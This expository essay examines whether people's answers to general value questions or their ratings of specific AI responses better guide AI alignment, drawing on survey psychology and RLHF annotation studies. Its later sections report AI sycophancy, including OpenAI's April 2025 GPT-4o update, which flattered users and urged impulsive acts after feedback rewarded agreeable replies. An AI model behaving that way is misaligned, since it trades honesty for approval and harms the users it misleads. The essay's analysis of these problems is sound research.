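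People may also endorse a general reason that has little influence on their particular decisions. In an earlier experiment, participants agreed in general terms that punishment should both deter crime and give offenders what they deserve. They then chose sentences for a concrete case. Their sentences depended on the seriousness of the offence, but mostly not on the chance of catching offenders or on whether the trial would be publicised, although both of these should matter to anyone trying to deter crime. This is close to the contrast between a stated priority (how important people say something is) and a revealed weight (how important an analyst estimates it is from their choices).

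### Psychological distance and construal level theory

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that seem more distant, representing them by their general features instead of their details. Distance can be temporal, spatial or social, and an event also seems more distant the more hypothetical it is. For example, someone may think of a move as a fresh start when it is a year away, but think about packing boxes the day before.

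Eyal, Liberman and Trope applied this to morality in 2008. They reasoned that moral principles are abstract, so distance should give principles more weight and mitigating details less. One of their scenarios describes a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception and agree to keep it secret. They predicted that a reader who imagined this happening in a year would think mainly of incest, while one who imagined it happening tomorrow would notice the precautions and judge less harshly. In their studies, all conducted in Israel, greater distance went with more extreme moral judgements. If the theory holds for judgements about AI, people who state principles long before they see any output should rely on those principles more than people who are looking at a response.

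Psychologists at Northwestern University tried to extend this finding and got the opposite result. In their first experiments, they put students into an abstract or a concrete frame of mind. Some students explained *why* they would look after their health, then gave a reason for that reason, and so on. Others explained *how* they would do it, in more and more specific steps. Everyone then read the same scenarios. In the table, higher averages mean harsher judgements of wrongs and more favourable judgements of good deeds. The scales differ, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

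| Students | Task beforehand | What they judged | Average after concrete task | Average after abstract task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | How or why to stay healthy | Four wrongs, including incest and cheating in an exam | 3.67 | 2.55 |
| 46 | How or why to stay healthy | Two wrongs from student life | 4.52 | 4.17 |
| 32 | How or why to stay healthy | Two good deeds | 4.75 | 4.03 |
| 42 | Naming examples or categories of animals | The same four wrongs | 3.45 | 2.64 |

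The task did seem to change how students thought. In the second experiment, students who had answered "why" used more abstract language when they retold the stories. But they also judged the wrongs less harshly, the opposite of what Eyal and colleagues' reasoning predicts.

The fifth experiment repeated one of the Israeli studies with 36 students, who imagined the acts taking place tomorrow or in a year. According to the paper, the students again judged the nearer acts more harshly. But on a scale where higher means harsher, the printed averages are higher for the distant acts (3.48) than for the near ones (2.04). The paper may have swapped the two numbers, but if they are correct, this experiment supports Eyal and colleagues.

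The other four results are also weaker than they look. Each group had only about 16 to 23 students. In four of the five experiments, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large if the manipulation had no effect) was between 0.02 and 0.03, not far below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Even a real effect would seldom produce such uniform results with samples this small. Eyal then repeated two of the American experiments with Israeli participants. One found a difference in the same direction as the American result, but it was not statistically significant. The other found little or no effect.

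Other studies have had conflicting results. Agerström and Björklund found that people judged a failure to help more harshly when it was distant in time, as Eyal and colleagues would expect. A 2012 paper by Lammers on hypocrisy contained four comparisons similar to theirs, and all four had the opposite result. *Construal Level Theory and Moral Judgments* (2017), a literature review, concludes that most studies find stronger moral judgements after abstract thinking, but that the results are inconsistent and the methods have limitations. Counting published studies can't settle the question if studies with a clear result are more likely to be published.

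A later review, *Explaining the Complex Effect of Construal Level on Moral and Political Attitudes*, suggests three reasons for the conflict. People have different core values, so abstract thinking could push two people in opposite directions if it makes each rely more on their own. Experiments may also confuse the effect of abstraction with that of a shift between judging acts by their consequences and judging them by duties. And different ways of making people think abstractly, such as imagining next year or answering "why" questions, may have different effects. Each suggestion is plausible, but a theory that can explain either result after the fact is little help in predicting a new survey's result. For moral judgement, construal level theory gives a reason to expect that distance might matter but does not reliably predict the direction of the effect.

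This doesn't undermine the experiments on responsibility and law, which gave people different questions. Most of the construal experiments asked everyone the same question but put them in different frames of mind. A vote on principles differs from a rating task mainly in what people read, so the experiments on responsibility and law are the closer comparison.

### From moral cases to AI responses

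None of these experiments asked how an AI should behave. A version about the novelist could use three levels of detail, as the legal scenarios did. One group would say whether an assistant should tell users when their work isn't good enough. A second would answer the same question about a first-time author whose weak chapter has four years' work behind it. A third would answer it about the same author, now given a name and a home town. All three groups would answer yes or no without seeing any model output.

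Testing response feedback would require a fourth group that reads the blunt reply itself. If this group answered differently from the third, the reply's length or tone might be the cause, since the case would be equally concrete for both. The experiments on law and responsibility provide evidence about the first three groups but little about the fourth.

The effect may also differ in size for chatbot prompts. Most of the experiments describe someone who has done something seriously wrong or could lose something important, and a large share of chatbot prompts involve neither. If emotion produces the effect, it should be small for a request to fix a spreadsheet and larger for the novelist. If concreteness alone can produce it, as the experiments on explanations of behaviour suggest, people might also answer abstract and concrete questions about spreadsheets differently.

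## Why answers to general value questions can mislead

When a person's answer to a general question conflicts with their answer about a specific case, either answer could be the less reliable one. Survey researchers have studied general questions, mostly about politics, for more than sixty years and have found several reasons why "strongly agree" may not express a settled view. The same problems could affect a vote on AI principles, especially because many voters will be reading a statement such as "respect users' autonomy" for the first time.

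### Answers from people who have no opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had picked a side at random.

People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have predicted better, because there had been less time for further changes. Converse concluded that some people had fixed opinions and nearly all the others were answering more or less at random. This explanation fitted the answers about government and private business in housing and electricity almost perfectly, and the answers to other questions somewhat less well.

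A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question. Suppose 30 people in 100 have fixed opinions and the other 70 answer by tossing a coin. If they are all asked the same question twice, the 30 will repeat their answers, and so will about 35 of the 70, by chance. About 65 in 100 will therefore give the same answer both times, which matches Converse's figure of 13 in 20.

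Now suppose the same mixture of people votes on "respect users' autonomy", and 24 of the 30 with an opinion support it. The coin-tossers add 35 votes to each side, so the principle gets 59% of the vote. A developer would probably conclude that the public was split, when in fact most people had no view and 80% of those who did supported the principle.

Other researchers attribute much of the instability to the questions, which even people with real opinions may find hard to answer consistently. Converse replied that people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the standard question about it. The questions seem to have worked for people who already cared about the issue.

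Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid appearing ignorant. Even knowledgeable people give them when they have never considered the question. For example, someone who uses a chatbot every day may never have wondered how much it should respect her autonomy.

Many answers are less stable than fixed opinions but more stable than random guesses. They express constructed preferences, which people assemble while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when they read that a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when they read that it has a "10% mortality rate". Some people also choose A over B, but rate B higher when they score each one. A woman who has just read about a chatbot that nagged its users may think of nagging when she votes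 on autonomy. If she has just read about someone who followed dangerous medical advice, she may think of protection instead and, just as sincerely, vote the other way.

Ghafouri and colleagues think developers can still use constructed preferences. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A. The problem arises when her choice depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options, or reflects no preference at all.

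### Agreement that disappears in the details

People who agree almost unanimously on general principles can still be divided. In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) tested the common claim among political theorists that a democracy needs almost everyone to agree on its basic principles. They interviewed a random 1% of the registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7% and 98.0% agreed with general statements such as "Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy."

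The interviewers also asked about ten applications of these principles, including whether only taxpayers should vote in a city referendum on tax-funded projects, whether the city should let someone give a speech against religion, and whether it should let a Communist run for mayor. Agreement didn't reach 90% on any of the ten in either city, and on six, voters in both cities were closer to an even split than to unanimity. On the taxpayer question, most people contradicted the general statement about equal influence. Even among highly educated voters, who applied the principles most consistently overall, 75.8% in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee would have kept non-taxpayers from voting in the referendum.

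This may not be a real contradiction. A voter who endorsed equal influence could have been thinking of elections, and could still believe that the people who pay for a swimming pool should decide whether to build it. Prothro and Grigg accept that restricting the vote might be good policy, but point out that the general statement contained no such exception. People may vote for an unqualified AI principle with similar unstated exceptions in mind.

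Later surveys found similar gaps. In one by McClosky and Brill in 1983, 89% of Americans believed in free speech for all "no matter what their views might be", but only 29% would have let groups like the Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan put their views on public television. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, note that these answers may not conflict either, since someone can have free speech without a right to appear on television. Researchers on racial attitudes describe a related "principle–implementation gap", in which people support equality but oppose the policies meant to bring it about. They may oppose a policy because of its cost or because they distrust the government, so the gap doesn't prove that their support for equality is insincere.

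### Values that people have never had to defend

People readily agree with general values partly because few ever question them. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that many values are cultural truisms, widely shared beliefs that people rarely examine. If so, people should have few reasons ready to support these values, and looking for reasons might unsettle their agreement.

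They tested this in three experiments. In the first, analysing their reasons for holding particular values led participants to change those values. In the second, this happened only when the experimenters hadn't supplied supporting reasons, which suggests that a lack of reasons caused the change. In the third, the effect appeared across people with varied personal characteristics. In a follow-up, *The vulnerability of values to attack* (Bernard, Maio and Olson, 2003), some participants worked out a defence of equality before they read a message attacking it. The message persuaded them less than it persuaded those who had prepared no defence.

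This kind of research usually asks people to rate a value as a "guiding principle in your life". Baron and Leshner caution that such a rating doesn't show how much people would give up for the value, and that it could change because someone now reads the word differently. For example, a person who thinks hard about "equality" may start out rating equal incomes and end up rating equal opportunity.

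Under either explanation, a vote on AI principles may depend on what happens just before it. Voters who spend an afternoon discussing why privacy matters may score it differently from voters who click through a list, even if the discussion introduces no new facts. A well-argued campaign against a principle could also shift many votes if the principle's supporters have never heard an objection to it.

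### One word, several things in mind

People who share a value such as "be honest" may mean different things by it. Psychologists call the behaviour that someone uses to exemplify a value its instantiation. Earlier research had found that people within one country differ far more in their values than the averages for different countries do. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) therefore studied students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to see whether countries differ more in the behaviour people associate with a value than in how important they consider it. Their first study, with 630 students, found several meaningful differences between countries in the behaviour students had in mind.

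If voters in all three countries gave "helpfulness" the same score, that would be weak evidence that they want similar responses, and a developer who assumed that one model would suit them all could be mistaken. The students were not a random sample of their countries, however, and the study's title mentions similarities as well as differences.

Questions about helpfulness may also lack measurement invariance, which means measuring the same thing in the same way in every group that answers. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. For the novelist with the weak chapter, an informative reply might list the chapter's faults, a supportive one acknowledge his four years of work, and an actionable one suggest cutting the first ten pages.

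Suppose people in one town mostly read "helpful" as informative, and people in another mostly read it as supportive. If both towns rate its importance at 9 out of 10 on average, the identical averages hide a disagreement. If the second town's average is 6 instead, its people may still care just as much as the first town's about informative replies, because they were rating the importance of support. Comparing the averages is a mistake in both cases, because the two towns in effect answered different questions.

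If people disagree because they want different things, a developer could let each user adjust the model, but if they disagree because they read a word in the question differently, the developer should rewrite the question first.

### Values that people call absolute

Some people say that no benefit, however large, could justify acting against one of their values. Baron and Leshner call these protected values. Someone with a protected value for honesty would give it infinite weight against kindness, so no amount of kindness could make up for even a slightly dishonest reply. A single such person would make the average of everyone's weights infinite.

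Baron and Leshner ran seven experiments on how firmly people hold these values. In the first, 50 students considered 13 acts, such as a company dumping its rubbish in a river. On average, they judged 57% of the acts unacceptable whatever the benefits. An interviewer then asked them to imagine benefits that would make each act acceptable. They could do this for 53% of the acts they had ruled out, but they changed their answers for only about 10%.

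A later experiment produced a clearer effect. Among participants who had to think of counterexamples for half of a list of acts, the share of absolute answers about that half fell from 48% to 34%. Their answers about the other half hardly changed. People seem not to look for exceptions unless asked.

Describing the harm as a small risk instead of a certain loss had a larger effect. In the sixth experiment, 49 participants played a government official deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Each case paired a harm, such as the extinction of a wild plant, with a benefit, such as less malnutrition among children, and participants said whether they would accept any harm at all. The table shows how often they approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

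| Chance of the harm | Approved when they had no protected value | Approved when they had a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

If a value had infinite weight, even a tiny chance of violating it would outweigh any benefit, and every figure in the last column would be zero. Baron and Leshner acknowledge that participants may have treated one in 10 million as no risk, so their last experiment also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125. People with protected values were more willing to accept one occurrence than 125, although an absolute value would rule out both.

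Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". That seems fair for the wheat example, but less so for the first experiment, in which participants kept nine in ten of their absolute answers. In the second experiment, participants could choose milder options, such as saying that an act was generally wrong but that there should be exceptions. In 38% of cases, they still said they couldn't imagine any situation in which the act was acceptable.

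Suppose most voters endorse "An AI must never reveal private information". No developer can reduce the chance of a leak to zero. If the chance were one in 10 million per conversation, a billion conversations would produce about 100 leaks. A developer who took "never" literally couldn't release the model, while one who treated privacy as an ordinary preference might trade away more of it than voters would tolerate. The vote doesn't show how many leaks voters would accept.

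### Agreeing with everything, looking good and running out of scale

The format of a question can distort answers even when people have opinions. One such distortion is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In one explanation, which *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* takes from Knowles and Condon, people first accept a statement automatically as part of understanding it, and only then consider whether to reject it. The second step takes effort, so a tired or uninterested person may skip it.

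Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, is more common in some groups than in others. *Clusters of cultures*, which examines survey questions about family and gender roles across Europe, cites studies that found more acquiescence among older people and people with less education. It also cites a study that found more in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. A survey can therefore seem to show that countries differ in how much they value something when they actually differ in how readily people agree.

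Acquiescence could give two opposed principles majority support. Suppose 30 of 100 voters agree with every statement. Of the other 70, 40 think an AI should answer every question and 30 think it should refuse some. "An AI should answer every question" gets 70% (40 + 30), and "An AI should refuse some questions" gets 60% (30 + 30). A constitution that included every principle with majority support would contain both.

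Asking both questions reveals the problem, and subtracting one result from the other removes it, because the 30 people who agree with everything cancel out. The remaining ten-point lead matches the balance among the people who thought about it. Personality questionnaires often use this method. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* describes one with equal numbers of statements worded in each direction, so that a habit of agreeing raises and lowers a person's score by the same amount. Statistical models of this habit have had mixed success. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* found that allowing for it was enough to show that a short German questionnaire measured a single trait. But *Modeling Wording Effects* concludes that such models don't help recover the score a person would have had without the distortion.

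Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make a person look good. A voter who sees no need for an AI to treat all religions alike may still endorse the principle, because rejecting it would look intolerant. But which answers look good depends on the time and place. In Tallahassee in 1960, 42.0% of Prothro and Grigg's participants told an interviewer that the city shouldn't let a Black person run for mayor.

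Acquiescence, social desirability and sincere agreement all push answers towards the top of the scale. A ceiling effect occurs when so many answers are at or near the top that they no longer distinguish between people or between items. Levels of agreement with Prothro and Grigg's general statements were all within 3.3 percentage points of each other, and in a more recent survey, individual AI principles all scored near the ceiling. A developer who has room for only five principles can't use scores like these to choose them. Ceiling effects also make it harder to relate general answers to choices between responses. When people rate both honesty and kindness 5 out of 5, their ratings can't predict which of them will choose the blunt reply to the novelist.

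### Better questions and their limits

Having people rank values instead of rating them avoids a ceiling effect, because only one value can come first. But when Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, had the same participants rank and rate 42 values, the ratings had greater predictive validity. Many researchers had assumed that rankings were more valid, since they make people distinguish between values they regard similarly. A ranking may also force people to invent differences. Someone who cares equally about honesty and kindness has to put one above the other, and may produce the same list as someone who cares far more about honesty. Few people can put 42 items in a meaningful order, though, so rankings might have done better with a shorter list.

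A forced trade-off asks how much of one value a person would give up for another. For example, a researcher might ask whether someone would accept an assistant that was wrong slightly more often if it never insulted anyone. Baron and Leshner suggest starting with small amounts and low probabilities, which even people with protected values will often consider, and then extrapolating to larger ones. They leave open whether people would accept the extrapolation. Some people may also reject the question. *What's bad is easy* discusses research by Philip Tetlock and colleagues on taboo trade-offs, which typically arise when a researcher asks people to express something like freedom in an unfamiliar unit such as dollars. If people who refuse to answer are dropped from the results, the results will omit those who feel most strongly.

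Paired wordings test whether an answer depends on a particular phrase. A survey might include both "be honest" and "do not deceive", several pages apart. Someone who strongly supports one and is indifferent to the other may not have a settled view, or may have noticed a real difference between them. For example, an assistant that declines to tell a novelist whether his chapter is ready hasn't deceived him, but it hasn't been very honest with him either. This pair also can't detect acquiescence, because someone who agrees with everything will endorse both. To detect it, the survey needs a statement in the opposite direction, such as "An assistant may deceive users to spare their feelings."

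People without an opinion need a way to say so. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. The option probably removes some answers from people who have no real opinion, but it also makes it easy for people with a weak or complicated opinion not to give it. If older or less confident people choose it more often, the remaining votes will represent them less well.

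Researchers can also ask the same question again weeks later and give less weight to people who change their answers, but some random answers will match by chance. With Converse's mixture, 30 people in 100 would give the same answer three times because they had an opinion, and about 17 or 18 of the 70 who answered at random would do so by chance. More than a third of the people who looked consistent would therefore have no opinion. Asking again also won't reveal that people read a word differently, since someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will answer consistently. To find those differences, researchers can ask people what they meant. They can also check for differential item functioning, where people from different groups who answer related questions alike answer this one differently.

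### When a general answer deserves trust

General values can be real and lasting. Pakizeh et al. (2007) summarise research that found values to be somewhat stable, resistant to change and among the most important predictors of attitudes and behaviour, though sensitive to context. Converse's data also contained one very stable general attitude, people's identification with a political party. Someone who has thought about privacy for years may give equally reliable answers about it.

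Answers to concrete questions aren't necessarily a better guide to behaviour than answers to general ones. Among Prothro and Grigg's Tallahassee participants, 42.0% said that the city shouldn't let a Black person run for mayor. But a Black candidate had campaigned for the office a few months earlier, and white residents had made no effort to obstruct him. Their behaviour was closer to the general principles that nearly everybody endorsed. Prothro and Grigg attributed this mainly to apathy and habit rather than to commitment to the principles, but an analyst who relied only on the concrete answers would have made the wrong prediction.

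Judging in general terms may also make people fairer, because they can't always tell which answer would benefit them. The philosopher John Rawls proposed an extreme version of this idea, the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles for a society without knowing their position in it. As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains, they also don't know their race, gender, wealth, abilities or education. Rawls predicted that they would choose principles that prioritised the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximise the total benefit.

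Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, applied a limited version of this idea to AI in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group that harvested trees in a computer game. The other three members were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were people. Some positions in the group had much better harvests than others. An AI assistant could help, and the participant chose its principle:

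- help the players who were most disadvantaged at the start;
- collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping those in the best positions.

All participants were given the same game, the same two principles and the same chart of what each principle would do for the group. The researchers varied only whether participants knew their own position when they chose. In the first four studies, those who didn't know were more likely to help the worst-off. In the largest study that used the simple version of the game, with 890 participants, the odds ratio was 2.6. If a third of the informed participants had chosen to help the worst-off, for example, about 57% of the uninformed ones would have done so. The effect also appeared when participants played the game in real time, and even when they knew that the other players were bots.

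To test whether people would stand by their choice once they had something to lose, the researchers gave participants new positions after the game, told them what these were and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. Some participants who had received help under their first choice would now do better under the other principle. In the 890-person study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off without knowing their position kept that principle, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their position. Few of those who had chosen to maximise the harvest kept that principle in either group (29% and 33%, respectively). People therefore seem to have stood by the principle of helping the worst-off rather than by whatever they had chosen behind the veil.

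Concern for fairness may explain this. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness in explaining their choice accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have used fairness to justify a choice made for other reasons.

The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only the charts, and found no significant effect of the veil on people's choices. With 235 participants, it could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, it raises the possibility that the words "most disadvantaged" contributed to the veil's effect when the descriptions were included. If so, that result depends partly on wording, as many other answers to general questions do.

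These experiments support having people choose without knowing their own position, which is different from having them choose in general terms. Both groups chose between the same two general principles, but those who knew their positions were less inclined to help the worst-off. In an ordinary vote on AI principles, a novelist knows he is a novelist and can guess how "be honest with users about their work" would affect him. A researcher could instead use the veil of ignorance with a concrete case, by asking people to choose a reply to the first-time author before telling them whether they would be the author or the agent who receives the chapter.

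It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond the game. The harvest had exact quantities and a clear worst-off player, which many disputes about chatbots lack. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers said they would like to see the experiment repeated with other uses of AI and in a wider range of regions and cultures.

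## Why ratings of specific responses can mislead

Someone choosing between two replies to the novelist can read both, so she doesn't have to imagine what "be kind" would lead an assistant to write. But she may still have no opinion, choose differently next week, or pick one because it is longer. Feedback on responses therefore can't be treated as the correct standard for judging what people say about principles.

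### Two ratings of the same reply

Unlike Converse, developers seldom ask people the same question twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM. They used a language model to score how similar two texts were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts, and kept pairs from the same annotator that scored at least 0.9. In 136 of the 683 pairs (about 20%), the annotator's two ratings differed by 15 points or more on the 100-point scale.

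Some of those annotators had good reason to give different ratings, because they were rating different responses. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, but the responses were identical in only 65. An appendix reports a much larger count at the same threshold, with gaps of that size in 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%). The two counts are hard to reconcile, though the larger one may include different responses to the same prompt, which PRISM asked people to tell apart.

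The strictest comparison left 44 pairs of ratings in which the same person scored the same model's identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. In one case, a user typed a greeting, and the model greeted them back and offered to help. The user rated this reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The researchers classed 25 of the 44 pairs (57%) as non-attitudes, mostly because nobody seemed likely to have a real preference about a routine greeting or a correct answer to a simple question. They classed 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a reply that declined to say whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four pairs looked like mistakes, including one in which a reply that only repeated the prompt received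 a 91. The remaining pair seemed to reflect a real but unsettled opinion.

These percentages describe pairs that the researchers selected for their large gaps, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. The classification also depends on whether the researchers could imagine a preference that would explain the scores, and they couldn't for the greeting. But PRISM participants rated competing answers together, so a plain greeting may have been the best of one set and the worst of another. The participant may therefore have had an opinion each time, though a developer who compared the scores across conversations would still be misled.

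### Two wordings of the same request

The other dataset the team examined comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Participants judged users' requests rather than a model's responses, but the task was just as specific. A language model had written versions of many requests at 11 levels of harm. Li and colleagues chose the prompts from these and deliberately favoured borderline cases, aiming to take 64% from the middle three levels.

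Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7 and found seven pairs of prompts. They judged three of these pairs to be the same request in different words. In those three, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

| What both prompts asked about | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
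|---|---|---|---|
| Where bank executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to look for security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

In the most extreme case, an annotator gave one wording of the reactor request 100 and the other 0.

A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others might disagree. One education prompt concerned a bank's senior executives in general, while the other concerned only its chief executive. The second reactor prompt was about maximising power, and someone who skimmed the part about disabling safeguards may have taken it for ordinary engineering. Three pairs are also too few to show how often wording matters. The team's follow-up survey had only 15 participants and two pairs of prompts, and about 13% of the participants gave equivalent wordings scores at least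 15 points apart.

### Whether inconsistent annotators change the result

Unstable ratings matter more if they push the overall result in one direction. To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the harm prompts into themes such as privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variance of ratings within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of that annotator's ratings drawn at random. Annotators with a ratio below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than those above it.

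The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators and letting the majority decide whether a prompt scored above 50. They report that leaving out the more inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The numbers in their appendix are smaller. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when the panels contained only the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they contained only the less consistent half. Out of 150 prompts, 17 would be 11.3%, and adding the 11 would give 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine the two tests.

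The ratio is also a doubtful measure of reliability. The prompts ranged from harmless to severe by design, so an annotator who distinguishes a mild question about privacy from an alarming one will give more varied ratings within that theme than one who rates every privacy prompt at 90. Dropping the "inconsistent" annotators could therefore remove the people who read most carefully. Most annotators' ratings did vary less within themes than chance would predict, so they were not random. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

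### Length, confidence and agreement

An annotator who rates consistently may still be responding to something the researcher didn't ask about. Chen and colleagues list three such biases documented by 2024: models that imitate human judges favoured longer responses, people overestimated how factual assertive responses were, and people preferred responses that agreed with them.

An analysis of PRISM suggests that length affects how people perceive an answer as well as how much they like it. Participants tended to consider their chosen answer more factual and informative when it was longer than its rivals. The density of numbers and names, a rough measure of factual content, was barely associated with these judgments. Participants may have been right, since longer answers can contain more facts, but a model trained on ratings like these could get credit for accuracy just by adding words.

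Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) attributes its appeal to people's wish to see themselves as generous and honourable, which a flattering reply satisfies without requiring them to change.

Coelho and Hale asked people in an international survey what they wanted from AI, and truthfulness was the value they mentioned most often. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how people rate a model that puts accuracy first. They told one version of GPT-5.4-mini to prioritise accuracy over agreement, one to be gently validating and one to be strongly validating, and gave a fourth no such instructions. A simulated user then repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version finished with the right answer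 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without instructions and 8.7% for the strongly validating version.

Next, 200 people each used one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On a five-point scale, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly validating version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without instructions. But neither validating version scored significantly higher than the version without instructions, which already sided with users' stated opinions 72–80% of the time in separate tests.

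The instructions affected warmth as well as agreement, so participants may have disliked how the accuracy-first version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. The policy questions also had no settled answers, so no one chose a wrong answer over a right one. The ratings show that people can like a less reliable model better, but not that they knowingly prefer falsehoods.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) kept the instructions about tone and style the same and varied only how the AI treated people's views. In one experiment, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without labels, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. These people were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best and was easiest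 to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic AI scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for recognising people's strengths, but not detectably higher for practical advice. People seem to have distinguished feeling supported from receiving better advice, but a single overall rating would have combined the two.

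Some effects also come too late for a rating to reflect them. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used a sycophantic AI found their conversations with it more helpful than those who used a neutral one did, but they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

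According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thinks user feedback probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

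The same kind of feedback also helped the update pass review. Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new model, and their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage suggested they liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

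In an earlier statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to apply its principles, and conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. If OpenAI's account is right, ratings meant to teach the model to follow the principles instead rewarded it for breaking one.

The account is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes, which included how the model used its memory of past conversations. The episode also doesn't simply show that principles are a better guide than concrete judgements, because the testers who had doubts were reacting to particular responses too. But they knew the Model Spec well and had spent a lot of time with the model, whereas a user can give a thumbs rating after reading one reply.

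### Whether the errors average out

Defenders of response feedback can reply that individual errors cancel out across many ratings, which is true if the errors have nothing to do with the responses. Suppose 100 people choose between the blunt and gentle replies to the novelist. Sixty have a real preference, and 48 of those prefer the blunt reply. If the other 40 choose at random, the blunt reply gets about 68 votes. A reward model fitted to all 100 choices would still score the blunt reply higher, but by 0.75 instead of the 1.39 it would estimate from the 60 alone.

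Now suppose that those 40 people all pick the longer reply, which is the gentle one. The blunt reply loses by 48 votes to 52, and recruiting more people with the same habits won't change the result.

The harm ratings contain examples of both. For the prompts about security flaws, more than a fifth of annotators gave the two wordings very different scores, but the average scores differed by only about one point. For the reactor, the averages of 91 people's ratings still differed by 15 points.

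Better statistical models could handle some of this, for example by estimating how reliable each annotator is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but object that the models treat non-attitudes and constructed preferences as different amounts of the same noise, even though a developer can still learn from constructed preferences. A more basic obstacle is that a single rating doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the annotator had an opinion, whichever model is used. A model can adjust for length, but somebody first has to decide how much of people's preference for long answers is bias and how much is a reasonable wish for detail.

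Repeating items would help identify unstable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. Repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 rating project. But as with survey questions, repetition would miss stable biases, such as a habit of rewarding flattery.

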